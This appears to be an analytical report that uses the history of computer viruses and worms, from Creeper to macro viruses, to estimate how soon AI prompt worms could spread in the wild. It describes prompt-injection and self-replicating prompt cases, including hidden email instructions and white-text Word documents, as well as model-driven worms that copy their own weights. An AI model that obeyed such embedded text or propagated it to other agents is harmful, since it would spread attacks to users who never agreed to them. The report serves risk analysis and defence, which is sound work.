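# The lag between proof of concept and outbreak in computer virus history, and what it suggests for AI prompt worms

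## What counts as a proof of concept, a wild virus and an outbreak

A prompt worm is text that gets an AI system to carry out an instruction and pass the same text on to other AI systems. Three researchers demonstrated one in a laboratory in early 2024, as Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* reported at the time, and other groups have built more since. With earlier kinds of self-copying software, somebody often showed that the idea could work days to decades before ordinary users encountered it, though in some cases users encountered it first. Whether that record can help predict when a prompt worm is likely to spread outside the laboratory depends on how these events are dated, which in turn depends on definitions that people have used loosely since the 1980s.

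### Viruses and worms

A computer virus is code that copies itself into a host and runs when the host runs. The host may be a program, the start-up section of a disk, or a document that contains commands. A worm is a complete program that needs no host. It starts its own copies and travels from machine to machine over a network. *Threat Assessment of Malicious Code and External Attacks* (Bassham and Polk, 1992), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made this distinction and noted that, until then, viruses had struck almost only personal computers, while worms had struck only multi-user systems.

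Some programs are hard to classify. In December 1987 users of IBM mainframes received an electronic Christmas card containing a small program that drew a tree on the screen and mailed itself to everyone in the user's address lists. It behaved much like a worm, but it did nothing until the recipient ran it, and Bassham and Polk class it as a trojan horse (a program with a hidden extra function) that happened to replicate. The definition of a virus is also disputed. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, the computer scientist Spafford (1994) complained that Fred Cohen's formal definition, from 1983, is so broad that it includes ordinary compilers and text editors. A historian who adopts Cohen's definition will date the first virus earlier than one who adopts Spafford's, and every delay counted from that date will be longer.

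### Four events with dates

The history of any new kind of self-copying software contains up to four events that one can try to date.

In most accounts, the published idea comes first. In a 1975 novel, John Brunner described programs that roamed through networks. Seven years later, two researchers at Xerox published their account of working worms, which they named after Brunner's fictional programs.

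A proof of concept is a working demonstration that a kind of self-copying program is possible, and is not meant to spread. The program has to run and copy itself, so an argument that it would do so does not count.

A program is in the wild when it turns up on the machines of people who did not agree to take part in a test. One such machine is enough for a first wild sighting. The sighting always comes a little after the program arrives, and it may come much later if nobody was looking.

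An outbreak is sustained spread from victim to victim in the wild, beyond isolated sightings. Spread is sustained while each infection causes, on average, at least one new infection. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. They call a value of one the epidemic threshold, below which an infection dies out.

Bassham and Polk used a simpler division. They define a research virus as one written for study that has had almost no distribution to the public, and they consider a virus "in the wild" once people have seen it "with any regularity". (Viruses known only from the samples of researchers and collectors are also called zoo viruses.) This division suited a threat assessment, whose readers wanted to know which viruses they were likely to meet, but it omits some cases that matter for measuring delays. Spafford mentions early Apple II viruses that never circulated beyond a small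 population of users. People did not see these regularly, but they were not necessarily research viruses either. Such cases can be classified if a single unwilling victim counts as a wild sighting and "outbreak" is reserved for sustained spread.

An invented example shows how much the choice of events matters. Suppose a programmer describes in a newsletter in January 2001 how a virus could infect the files of a popular spreadsheet program. In March 2004 a researcher writes such a virus and shows it at a conference. In June 2004 a firm finds a similar virus on two of its computers, removes it, and hears no more of it. In September 2009 another virus of the same kind spreads from company to company for weeks.

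| Clock starts at | Until first wild sighting (June 2004) | Until outbreak (September 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Published idea (January 2001) | 3 years 5 months | 8 years 8 months |
| Working proof of concept (March 2004) | 3 months | 5 years 6 months |

All four figures are correct, so a writer can accurately quote three months to warn that attackers move fast, or nearly nine years to reassure. In this report, "lag" means the time from the first working proof of concept to either the first wild sighting or the first outbreak, with the end point named each time. The published idea is a poor starting point because a novelist can have an idea decades before there is any machine to run it on.

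These events don't always happen in this order. Hobbyists were writing viruses for the Apple II before Cohen began his academic experiments. When a virus appears in the wild before any researcher has demonstrated one, there is no lag as just defined, but the case should still be included because it helps show how much warning a demonstration can be expected to give.

### AI agents, prompt injections and prompt worms

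A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that can also act through tools such as email, files and a command line. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical agent into a model that does the reasoning, a layer of tools, stored files that the model reads at the start of every session, and written or programmed limits on its behaviour. The main security problem is that the owner's request, the stored files, incoming messages and fetched web pages all reach the model as one run of text. According to the paper, the model does not reliably separate its owner's words from a stranger's.

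Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in material that the AI system will read, and the system obeys it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to conning a person: a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model by slipping instructions into the conversation.

Spafford held that a virus cannot spread by infecting pure data, because no machine executes pure data. He allowed an exception for files that an application interprets, such as text files containing commands that an editor carries out when it opens them. For an AI agent, almost any text can fall under this exception, because the agent may follow commands in an email, calendar entry or code comment that other software treats only as data.

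A prompt worm is a prompt injection that also makes the agent pass a copy of it to other agents. OpenAI published a nearly harmless example on 25 September 2026, and CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, retells it in full. A user asks an AI assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and schedule the next session for Thursday at five. The email contains a hidden passage with instructions to reply only in Spanish and to quote the entire message word for word at the end of the reply, supposedly so that a scheduling system can index it. The assistant complies, so its Spanish reply contains the hidden passage too. If another assistant opens that reply, it reads the same instructions and may also follow them. The example would be harmful if the passage instructed the assistant to attach the latest invoices instead of replying in Spanish.

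Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, points out that OpenAI's published examples show one agent reproducing the text inside simulated tools, not a series of agents infecting one another. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard for their own experiments, counting an agent as infected only if the text has written itself into the agent's core configuration file, runs again at every new session, and spreads to further agents without more help from the attacker. An email assistant that quotes a message once and keeps nothing would not count as infected.

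The stricter standard, which requires persistence, seems too strict for dating an outbreak. A message could in principle spread across thousands of inboxes through assistants that each forwarded it once and retained nothing, and it would matter little to the inboxes' owners that no configuration file had changed. An outbreak requires a chain of copies that produce further copies among people who did not volunteer. Persistence is worth recording separately because it makes a chain more likely to last.

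The word "worm" is also a little loose. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, describes an attack by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's Copilot assistant for Word. Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background. When somebody used that document as a source for a new one, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file, which became a carrier too. The text spreads only when a person uses a document containing it, so by the definitions of 1992 it is closer to a virus. "Prompt worm" has become the usual name for the whole family, and the name is harmless as long as nobody infers that the text always spreads unaided.

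Both these demonstrations also have more than one date. According to Cross, OpenAI's finding dates from 27 June 2026, about three months before the company disclosed it. Måløy waited 144 days before publishing, during which Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and twice failed to fix it. The lag properly starts when the demonstration first worked. But attackers can only copy a demonstration they have heard of, so the publication date is the one to use for judging its influence on them.

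### Worms that use a model, and worms that models obey

News reports also use the name "AI worm" for a different kind of malware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a model-driven worm, which uses a language model to choose its attacks. The worm breaks into a computer through an ordinary weakness, installs itself, and uses the model to examine the next target and find a way in. If an infected machine has a suitable graphics processor, the worm runs its own copy of the model there, and that copy also serves infected devices too weak to run one. The researchers tested the worm in 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had seeded with common vulnerabilities. On average, it copied itself to about 20 of them.

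A month earlier, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) described a similar experiment, in which a model breaks into a vulnerable server and sets up a copy of its own weights there. The copy can then repeat the process. Software is what spreads in both experiments.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes a prompt worm, which carries a fixed prompt, from a model-driven worm, which carries the ability to generate new attacks at run time. The two also differ in whether the victim needs to run a language model. A prompt worm can't spread without one, because the victim's own model copies it. A model-driven worm can infect victims that have no AI, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did with small networked devices.

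Model-driven worms and prompt worms call for different defences. Patching, dividing a network into separate segments and revoking stolen passwords all obstruct a model-driven worm, but AI companies' safety controls do not affect it if it runs on a freely downloadable model. The companies can do much more against a prompt worm. A provider that trains its model to ignore self-copying instructions changes many potential hosts at once, and OpenAI has said that it is training future models against self-copying injections.

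The press has used "AI worm" for both prompt worms and model-driven worms. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* applies the label to the prompt worm Morris II. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, applies it to the model-driven kind, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) discusses a worm of that kind under the heading "AI viruses". *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), published in October, defined AI worms as self-replicating programs that move between devices. It credited a new report from Anthropic with first identifying the threat, although Guan and colleagues had posted their preprint in June.

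Grouping different kinds of AI worm together can give the wrong lag. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the prompt worm Morris II to 5 March 2024 and classifies it as an exercise. The model-driven demonstrations date from May and June 2026. Suppose a model-driven worm caused an outbreak in the summer of 2027. A writer who counted from Morris II would report a lag of more than three years, when the lag for model-driven worms was about one year. The writer would also have learned nothing about prompt worms.

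### Reasoning from past cases

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. If six of ten earlier kinds of self-copying program had caused an outbreak within five years of their first demonstration (the numbers are invented), the base rate for five years would be 60 per cent. A forecaster would then raise or lower that estimate to account for how the new case differs from the earlier ones.

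Most of the judgement goes into choosing the reference class, which is the set of past cases used to make the estimate. Malware as a whole is a large class, but much of it has little in common with a prompt worm. Self-copying programs that moved into a new kind of host are a closer match, but there are far fewer of them, so adding or removing a single case can change the estimate considerably.

A case is censored if the awaited event had not happened when observation ended, so that only a minimum lag is known. Bassham and Polk wrote in October 1992 that academic work had shown viruses could live on multi-user systems, but that none had yet appeared there. Counted from Cohen's experiments of 1983, the lag to the first wild sighting is at least about nine years. Spafford's 1994 paper describes a similar situation on mainframes, where every virus reported by then had been a researcher's experiment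 in a controlled environment. Leaving such cases out would bias the estimate badly, because they are the slow ones and the ones that never happen. Prompt worms are also a censored case until someone finds one spreading in the wild. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI had no sign of its self-copying injections in real incidents as of late September 2026, though this covers only what one company had looked for and found.

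For each historical case, we ask how long the lag was, what determined its length, and whether the outbreak's author knew of the proof of concept.

Measuring the delay requires a named start and end. Its cause is harder to establish but more useful to know, because a delay carries over to a new case only if its cause does. For multi-user systems, Bassham and Polk pointed to the small number of machines and to the habits of the people who ran them, who tended to exchange source code rather than finished programs and so gave a virus few programs to infect. They rejected the explanation that a new kind of virus is difficult to write, because Cohen had needed only eight hours of expert work for a virus that could penetrate a Unix system, and the most complex viruses on personal computers had taken far more. If they are right, the nine-year delay was the time it took conditions to change and had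 little to do with attackers' skill.

What the lag measures depends on whether the virus writer knew of the demonstration. If the writer read the paper and adapted its method, the lag is the time it took to turn a publication into an outbreak. If the writer had never heard of it, two people had the same idea at different times, and the outbreak would probably have come on the same day had the researcher published nothing. Evidence is often thin because virus writers seldom record their sources, so many cases will have to be marked "unknown".

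## Case history: from research programs to Elk Cloner, Brain and the Morris worm, 1971 to 1988

Computer viruses were circulating before Fred Cohen's experiments of November 1983, which are the obvious starting point for their history because he demonstrated a virus under controlled conditions and recorded the results. At least two had spread among Apple II owners by then, and programs that copied themselves from machine to machine were more than a decade old.

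### Creeper, PERVADE and the Xerox worms

Creeper ran in 1971 on large computers running the TENEX operating system, and did little except move between them and display the message "I'M A CREEPER : CATCH ME IF YOU CAN". Priceonomics' *The first truly viral computer viruses were spread through floppy disks* describes it as a harmless experiment that could not leave its home network. A programmer then wrote Reaper, which travelled the same network deleting copies of Creeper.

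PERVADE has a better claim to have been in the wild. *The Program with a Personality* (Levy and Crandall, 2020) dates it to 1975. It ran on UNIVAC mainframes and came with a game called Animal. Whenever somebody played the game, PERVADE put a copy in every directory on the machine that lacked one. Within a week administrators at another corporate office noticed that Animal had appeared on their system, and some weeks later other companies found it too. None of them had agreed to a test, so this was a wild sighting. It is harder to say whether it was an outbreak, because PERVADE's author thought that requests for the game had spread it as much as the copying had.

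Shoch and Hupp (1980), in *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, described programs at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre (PARC) that ran across several computers at once, with one segment on each, and copied themselves onto idle ones. Shoch and Hupp wanted to put unused machines to work, and PARC's Alto computers suited that purpose. Cox (2008), in *Worms and Distributed Computations*, explains that an Alto had memory for only one program at a time, so a worm segment had an idle machine to itself.

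In a fuller article of March 1982, Shoch and Hupp reported that they had left a small worm running one night and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. When anyone restarted a machine, the worm reloaded and the machine crashed again. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted as it moved, and they cleared the network with a stop command they had built in. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, cites the Xerox worm as having caused an accidental denial of service. The crashed machines were in the laboratory's own building, so this was an experiment gone wrong, not an outbreak, but it showed that people running a self-copying program could lose control of it overnight without meaning any harm.

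### Two Apple II viruses from the winter of 1981–82

Rich Skrenta, a ninth-grader near Pittsburgh, liked to alter the pirated games he gave his friends so that they stopped working after a few plays and showed a taunting message. His friends learned to refuse his disks. In a 2000 interview quoted by Priceonomics, he said he then thought of leaving "a residue in the operating system of the school's Apple II", which would reach the next pupil who used the machine without restarting it. He wrote the program in two weeks and called it Elk Cloner.

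Published dates for Elk Cloner vary between 1981 and 1982. Salon's *The computer virus turns 25* (2007) reports that Skrenta was given his Apple II at Christmas 1981 and played tricks on his friends over the next few months. Priceonomics dates the pranks to 1981. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The father of the virus* (2007), based on an interview with Skrenta, reports that he wrote the virus over a winter break and began circulating it in early 1982. A2Central's *Author of Elk Cloner Apple II virus interviewed* (2012), which summarises a later interview, gives February 1982. Levy and Crandall, who corresponded with him in 2011, also date the release to 1982. Salon's timeline fits badly with a February release, because it leaves only about six weeks for months of pranks, the ban on his disks and two weeks of programming. Skrenta most likely wrote the virus in the winter of 1981–82 and released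 it in February 1982.

Elk Cloner depended on how people used the Apple II Plus. The machine had no hard disk, so users started it from a floppy disk, and many floppies carried a copy of the operating system, Apple DOS. In Levy and Crandall's reconstruction, an infected disk loaded the virus into memory along with DOS. When the user inserted another disk and listed its files or loaded a program, the virus checked a byte that DOS left unused to see whether the disk was already infected, and copied itself onto the disk if it was not. Users who restarted the machine with each new disk cleared the virus from memory and never passed it on.

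Skrenta was curious about how far Elk Cloner would spread, so he gave each batch of infected disks a serial number that would let him trace any copy he found to its release. One copy turned up on a disk belonging to his maths teacher, who accused Skrenta of breaking into his office. The virus also reached his cousins in Baltimore, and years later he heard of a sailor who had come across it around the time of the first Gulf War.

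This is enough to count as a sighting in the wild, but it is doubtful that Elk Cloner ever caused an outbreak. Ford and Spafford (2007), in *Happy Birthday, Dear Viruses*, write that it "came and went with little notice". Levy and Crandall searched for surviving copies in 9,369 downloaded images of Apple II disks. They excluded one because it exactly matched the Elk Cloner disk image on Skrenta's own website. Of the rest, 2,422 contained a version of DOS that the virus could have infected, but none carried it. If those 2,422 were a random sample of the disks in use, one could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one disk in 800 had been infected. But they are only the disks that collectors happened to keep, so the search is better evidence that the virus never became common nationally than that it died out quickly around Pittsburgh.

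Elk Cloner infections may also have gone unnoticed. The virus displayed a poem on the fiftieth start from an infected disk, if the user pressed the reset keys, but its other effects included a faint click, flashing text or a frozen machine. A restart cleared all of these, and in 1982 no one had any reason to suspect a virus. The first press mention that Levy and Crandall found was in *Scientific American* in March 1985, three years after the release.

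Joe Dellinger, an undergraduate at Texas A&M University, had much the same idea at almost the same time. Apple II History and CKnow's *Chapter 5 Apple Virus* both date his virus to the end of 1981, but in a December 1987 message to an Internet forum he recalled writing it in 1982. CKnow traces the idea to a conversation about how natural selection applied to pirated games, since people copied the good ones and let the poor ones die out. Dellinger found that he had to change only 16 bytes of Apple DOS to make it copy itself.

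Dellinger (1987), in *An ancient computer virus*, wrote that he wanted to see how long a virus would take to spread through his own disk collection. He kept it under "strict quarantine", but several friends let it escape before he had perfected it. An early version smeared the graphics in a game called Congo, and within a few weeks everybody's pirated copy had the problem.

Dellinger's virus is much less famous than Skrenta's, but it may be more instructive. The proof of concept itself became the wild virus, perhaps within a few weeks or months, without anyone needing to read a paper or intend harm.

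Elk Cloner was first seen in the wild about 21 months before Cohen's experiments, so the lag measured from those experiments is negative. Measured from Creeper, which had already shown that a program could copy itself, the lag is about eleven years. There is some case for starting from Creeper if the class is self-copying programs in general. But neither Creeper nor the Xerox worms inserted themselves into a host or travelled on disks, and it is hard to see what Skrenta could have taken from them beyond the basic idea. There seems to have been no earlier demonstration of a virus that spread on personal computers' disks, so anyone waiting for a researcher to demonstrate one before worrying about it would have had no warning.

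### Cohen's experiments, 1983 to 1984

Cohen wanted to learn how much damage a virus could do on a shared computer whose security was working as designed. Cohen (1984) reports in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* that he thought of the experiment on 3 November 1983 for a weekly seminar on computer security, and that Len Adleman suggested the name "virus". He had a working program after eight hours on a VAX 11/750, a shared machine running Unix. Within a week he had permission to test it, and he demonstrated it to the seminar on 10 November.

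Fred Cohen put the virus at the start of vd, a new program that drew pictures of how a user's files were organised, and announced vd on the system's bulletin board. Because the program was new, nobody knew how it normally behaved. Whenever another user ran it, the virus ran first, with that user's permissions, and could then infect programs that belonged to that user. Others who ran those programs would pass the infection on. When somebody with full control of the system ran an infected program, the virus would gain full control too.

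Cohen carried out each infection by hand, tracked where the virus went, encrypted the parts of the code an intruder would need, and cleaned the infected files afterwards. In all five runs he gained full rights on the system in less than an hour. The fastest run took under five minutes and the average was under 30 minutes. Cohen had expected the attack to succeed, but not so quickly. Even users who knew an attack was in progress were infected, and no one noticed the delay of less than half a second that the virus added.

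The administrators reacted by banning all further security experiments on the machine, including work that Cohen thought would have made it safer, such as tracking potential viruses. He then planned trials on other kinds of shared system. While he was negotiating for access, an experienced TOPS-20 user wrote a prototype virus in six hours. A novice on IBM's VM/370 needed 30 hours with an experienced programmer's help, and a novice on DEC's VMS took 20 hours alone. After several months the administrators refused permission. The security officer would not read the proposals, and the administrators would not release even sanitised logs for study.

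Cohen did get permission for a trial on a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell-LaPadula model, a policy for protecting military secrets. The model stops users from reading above their clearance or writing below it, but it lets a highly cleared user run a program that came from a lower level. In July 1984 a programmer who had never used an 1108 produced a first infection after 18 hours on the machine. After 26 hours, the programmer showed about ten people that the virus could spread from one security level to a higher one. Each programmer in the room was convinced that he could have written a better virus in the same time.

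Cohen and his collaborators also wrote much simpler viruses, which they did not get permission to try on systems in normal use:

| System or language | Time to write | Lines of code | Time per infection | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix on the VAX, in C | 8 hours | 200 | 0.5 seconds | Five runs among real users |
| Univac 1108 with Bell-LaPadula | 18 hours | 260 | 20 seconds | Demonstration on a dedicated machine |
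| Unix command language | 15 minutes | 7 | 2 seconds | None permitted |
| VMS command language | 30 minutes | 9 | 2 seconds | None permitted |
| Basic | 4 hours | 100 | 10 seconds | None permitted |

The Basic virus ran on several home and office machines, including the IBM PC. This matters for dating what came later, because it means an IBM PC virus existed by 1984. Cohen said little about it, however, and it infected programs only in their readable source form.

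In August 1984 Cohen obtained permission to record who shared programs with whom on Unix systems. On one of the two systems he reported, a virus that started with an ordinary user would have reached 24 other users on average, compared with 160 if it started from a system account. A few users did most of the sharing on these systems, including several the chief administrator had not expected. Cohen suggested that protecting such users would greatly slow a virus.

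Cohen concluded that the weakness lay in sharing itself. The longer version of his paper, published in 1987, argues that if user A can pass information to B, and B to C, then A can reach C whether or not B means to help. General-purpose computers also have no firm division between data and programs. Where people share freely, pass things on freely and run what they receive, a virus can therefore reach everyone connected to its starting point by any chain of sharing. Stopping it for certain means giving up one of those three freedoms, and Cohen thought only a limit on sharing and passing things on would be practical. Isolation was the only policy he could prove safe.

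Cohen also showed that no program can correctly identify every virus. Given a supposedly perfect detector, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector declares it harmless, so either answer would be wrong. Detectors could still catch particular viruses, as Cohen acknowledged, but users could not expect a general cure.

He thought the refusals prevented only legitimate work, since anyone who meant harm would not ask. The experiments support him at least on how little skill an attacker needed. By the end of 1984, writing the code took between a quarter of an hour and a few days, so its difficulty does not explain the further delay before the first outbreaks.

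### Brain

Basit and Amjad Farooq Alvi, brothers aged 17 and 24, ran a computer business in Lahore and sold medical software for the IBM PC. They told interviewers that they wrote Brain in 1986 to punish and track people who copied the software illegally. Amjad also said they had wanted to see whether the code would spread around the world or stay within a certain group. That sounds more like Skrenta's curiosity about his serial numbers than copy protection.

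Brain worked much like Elk Cloner. According to Solomon's *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, the brothers realised that the first section of a floppy disk holds code that the computer runs when it starts. They replaced that code with their own, which stayed in memory and copied itself onto each floppy disk the user accessed. The virus infected only one common size of floppy disk and labelled infected disks "(c) Brain".

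The virus also contained a message with the brothers' names, address and telephone numbers, and an invitation to contact them for a "vaccination". According to Priceonomics, the first call came from a woman in Miami who had found extra code on a floppy disk. The virus had spread from copies of the medical software to any disk used in an infected machine. Many more calls followed, a large share of them from the United States, and the brothers eventually had to change their telephone numbers. They say they stopped selling infected software in 1987.

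The lag from Cohen's demonstration to the first wild sighting of Brain depends on two dates, and neither is very secure. In *20 Years of Computer Viruses*, a post on the news site Slashdot, Tuxedo Jack (2006) dates Brain's discovery to 19 January 1986, citing an anniversary article in The Register. The copyright notice in the virus confirms the year but not the month. The lag was about 26 months if the January date is right, or about 37 if the discovery came at the end of 1986.

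The outbreak came later. The University of Delaware is usually named as the first large site. Solomon says staff there recognised the virus in 1987, whereas Priceonomics says 1986. The later year fits better with The New York Times' *Computer Systems Under Siege* (1988), which states that actual reports of virus infections had surfaced only in the previous nine months. If the outbreak is dated to Delaware in 1987, it came between three and a little over four years after Cohen's demonstration, much longer than the often-quoted 26 months, which is correct only for the first sighting.

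The evidence for Brain's reach consists of telephone calls and affected institutions, including a newspaper in Providence, Rhode Island, and is not enough to reliably count the infected machines. The contrast with Elk Cloner may also be partly because Brain was easier to identify. It put its name on the disk label and gave victims a number to call, so infected users were far more likely to notice the virus and tell someone.

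### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet. *Crisis and Aftermath*, Spafford's account of the incident, puts the start at some time after 5 p.m. The worm ran only on Sun-3 workstations and VAX computers with a version of Berkeley Unix. It exploited flaws in Unix's security and used some of the system's own utilities to spread, without anyone having to carry a disk or open a file. By early the next day people had found and published ways to contain and remove it, but it had already spread across a large part of the network. Ford and Spafford describe outages across the entire Internet, which was then small.

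At least a year probably passed between the first sighting of Brain in the wild and its first large cluster of infections. The Morris worm was first sighted on the night of its outbreak, so its lags to sighting and to outbreak are equal. Administrators had no warning from an earlier infection at one or two sites.

Las Vegas Sun's *Major computer viruses over 25 years* (2007) gives the standard estimate of the Morris worm's damage, 6,000 university and military computers. This number is usually explained as the product of two guesses, that about 60,000 computers were connected to the Internet and that the worm had infected a tenth of them. If so, it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The date of the outbreak does not depend on the estimate, since even a thousand machines infected in one night would count as sustained spread. But the estimate is too uncertain to show how fast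 the worm grew or what share of vulnerable machines it reached.

### How long the lags were, and what set them

The intervals differ a good deal depending on which demonstration one counts from.

| Demonstration | Later event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's virus, November 1983 | Elk Cloner in the wild, February 1982 | Minus 21 months |
| Dellinger's virus, about December 1981 | Escape of the same virus, probably early 1982 | Weeks to months |
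| Cohen's virus, November 1983 | First wild sighting of Brain, January 1986 | 26 months |
| Cohen's virus, November 1983 | Brain outbreak at Delaware, 1987 | 3 to 4 years |
| Cohen's virus, November 1983 | Morris worm, November 1988 | 5 years |
| Xerox worms, article of March 1982 | Morris worm, November 1988 | 6 years 8 months |
| Xerox worms, report of May 1980 | Morris worm, November 1988 | 8 years 6 months |

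The lag for the Morris worm is better measured from the Xerox programs than from Cohen's program, because the Xerox programs were also worms and Cohen's was a virus. The lag should start at the first working demonstration, so eight and a half years, counted from the report, is a better figure than the six years and eight months counted from the journal article. It may be slightly short, because the programs were running before the report appeared. However, the Xerox worms did not have to break into anything. A strict reader could say that nobody had demonstrated a worm that broke into other people's machines before Morris released one, which would make this another case without a positive lag.

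The most natural explanation for the wait between Elk Cloner and Brain is that few people had personal computers when Elk Cloner appeared. Scientific American's *Computer Viruses Are 25 Years Old* describes the computer users of 1982 as mainly hobbyists who swapped files by floppy disk, before business and science had widely adopted the machines. The two viruses used nearly the same mechanism, but Brain arrived when many more people had computers, and it spread much further. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two viruses, which also differed in how visible they were and how their authors distributed them.

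A small number of machines evidently did not prevent a first virus from appearing in the wild. Two people independently wrote Apple II viruses for Apple DOS 3.3 within about a year and a half of its release in August 1980. The IBM PC went on sale in 1981, and its first known wild virus came more than four years later. The gap was longer on the PC even though it came to dominate offices, which suggests that the number of machines was not the only factor. The Apple II's users may have included more teenagers and students who enjoyed taking the operating system apart.

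Elk Cloner, Dellinger's virus and Brain all needed people to swap disks, and in each case much of the swapping was software piracy. But people swapped disks in 1982 as well as in 1986, so the practice explains how the viruses spread but not why the outbreak came when it did. Hard disks do not explain the timing either, because Brain infected only floppy disks. Hard disks are sometimes credited with the success of viruses on the IBM PC, since a virus could settle on one and infect every floppy disk from there, but that would explain only the spread of later viruses.

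Network size probably mattered for the Morris worm. Creeper could run only under TENEX, and the Xerox worms ran on one company's research network. By 1988 tens of thousands of computers were connected, and enough of them ran closely related versions of Unix for one program to spread across much of the network. A worm of the same design in 1980 would have had far fewer computers to infect. We can't tell from the record when the network became large enough, because nobody released such a worm earlier. It might have been 1985 or 1988.

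The remaining condition is an author willing to release a virus. Cohen's timings suggest that a great many programmers could have written one by 1984, but unlike Skrenta, the Alvis and Morris, they did not release one. Few people then had anything to gain from doing so. Skrenta was playing a joke, and the Alvis were going after software pirates. When an event depends on one person with an unusual motive, its date is partly luck. Suppose that conditions had been right all along and that such people turned up at random, once every five years on average. There would still have been a one-in-ten chance that the wait was shorter than about three months or longer than about 15 years. A single observed lag of five years is therefore compatible with a very wide range of underlying rates.

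The effects of a willing author and of the number of machines are also hard to separate, because each new computer owner is both a potential victim and a potential virus author. Bassham and Polk noted that multi-user Unix, the system Cohen attacked, had seen no comparable virus outbreak by 1992. Tom Duff of Bell Labs had, however, experimented with a Unix virus in the meantime.

The Alvis had not heard of Skrenta or Elk Cloner when they wrote Brain, according to Priceonomics. It is unknown whether they had heard of Cohen's work, even at second hand. They used the word "virus" in their message a little over two years after Adleman proposed it at Cohen's seminar. The New York Times notes that the idea could have spread through Cohen's paper at a conference in Toronto in September 1984, or through a letter in *Scientific American* in March 1985 in which two Italian programmers gave what amounted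 to a blueprint for a virus on small personal computers. Brain appeared ten months after that letter. The shared word and the timing are weak evidence of a link, particularly as programmers had used "virus" for other kinds of code since the 1970s.

Morris is more likely to have known the literature, since he was a graduate student and his father was a leading government expert on computer security. *Happy birthday Morris worm* (McJones, 2019), a message to a Unix history mailing list, suggests that both the idea and the name may have come from the Xerox papers. It offers no evidence that Morris had read them, so whether he knew the literature is also unknown. Skrenta traced his idea to his friends' refusal to take his disks, and Cohen had not yet run his experiments when Skrenta wrote Elk Cloner.

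None of these programmers is known to have worked from a published demonstration. Cohen's experiments may have had no influence on Brain, which appeared 26 months later, or on the Morris worm, which appeared five years later.

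## Case history: macro viruses, 1989 to 1996

In December 1994 a programmer named Joel McNamara wrote a virus that infected Microsoft Word documents and a paper explaining how it worked. Eight months later researchers found a different Word virus, Concept, in the wild, and within a year it was probably the most common virus in the world. McNamara seems to have kept his virus private until after Concept appeared, so the two viruses may be unrelated despite the short gap between them.

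### How a document can carry a virus

A macro is a series of commands that an application carries out for its user, for example to format a table. Muttik (1999) explains in *Throwback Thursday* that users can record macros as keystrokes or write them in a macro language. If the language lets macros change files, somebody can write a macro virus, which is a macro that copies itself from file to file. Macro viruses fall under Spafford's exception for files that an application interprets.

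Word automatically ran macros that had certain reserved names. McNamara's *Document Macro Viruses* lists five triggers: starting Word, quitting Word, and creating, opening or closing a document. A macro could also take the name of one of Word's own commands. According to *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, such a macro replaced the command, so a macro named after the Save command ran whenever the user saved a file.

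Word stored macros in templates. It loaded the global template in every session, and the macros in that template worked in every document. Ordinary documents could not hold macros. But Word identified a file's type by its contents, not its extension, so a template with a document's extension opened like any other document.

A macro virus therefore spread in two steps. When the user opened or closed an infected document, the virus copied itself into Word's global template. Whenever the user then saved or closed another document, the virus converted that document into a template and copied itself into it. A colleague who opened the document infected the global template on their own machine. Unlike Elk Cloner, which was cleared from memory when an Apple II restarted, a macro virus was loaded again each time Word started, because it was stored in the global template.

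### From Highland's paper to McNamara's virus

The idea of a macro virus was already old by 1994. O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, a chapter from a book on malicious code, credits Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger with discussing such viruses in the 1980s and Harold Highland with a security paper about them in 1989. It does not credit Highland with a working virus, so this report treats his paper as a published idea, not a proof of concept. Antivirus researchers knew that macro viruses were possible and were puzzled that none spread widely in the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 or the word processor WordPerfect.

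McNamara took up the subject because of a hoax. In early December 1994, a rumour spread on America Online and the Internet that opening an email titled "Goodtimes" would infect the reader's computer. Most experts dismissed the rumour because a virus had to be a program and an email was only data. McNamara accepted that Goodtimes was a hoax but thought the general reassurance was wrong. He wrote that discussion of viruses in documents had been mostly theoretical and that he wanted to go further by presenting a real one. In comments dated 17 December 1994, he said his purpose was to reveal a significant security risk in software that runs macros automatically.

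McNamara called the virus DMV, for "document macro virus". It ran when the user closed a document, did no damage, and displayed a box after each step describing what it had just done. The Word version of his paper carried the virus, so a reader who closed it without taking precautions would see the virus work. He described DMV as "an extremely trivial piece of code" and expected malicious virus writers to discover the method eventually. He asked antivirus companies to search documents for automatic macros, and software makers to have their programs prompt users before running one. He also thought that small outbreaks might already have happened unnoticed inside companies, because no scanner checked for macro viruses.

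McNamara's paper does not give a release date, and other accounts disagree. According to the antivirus company F-Secure, he wrote the virus and published a detailed study in autumn 1994, but kept the virus itself "under wraps" until Concept was discovered in autumn 1995. O'Reilly's chapter dates the release of the first macro virus for Microsoft Office, presumably DMV, to December 1994.

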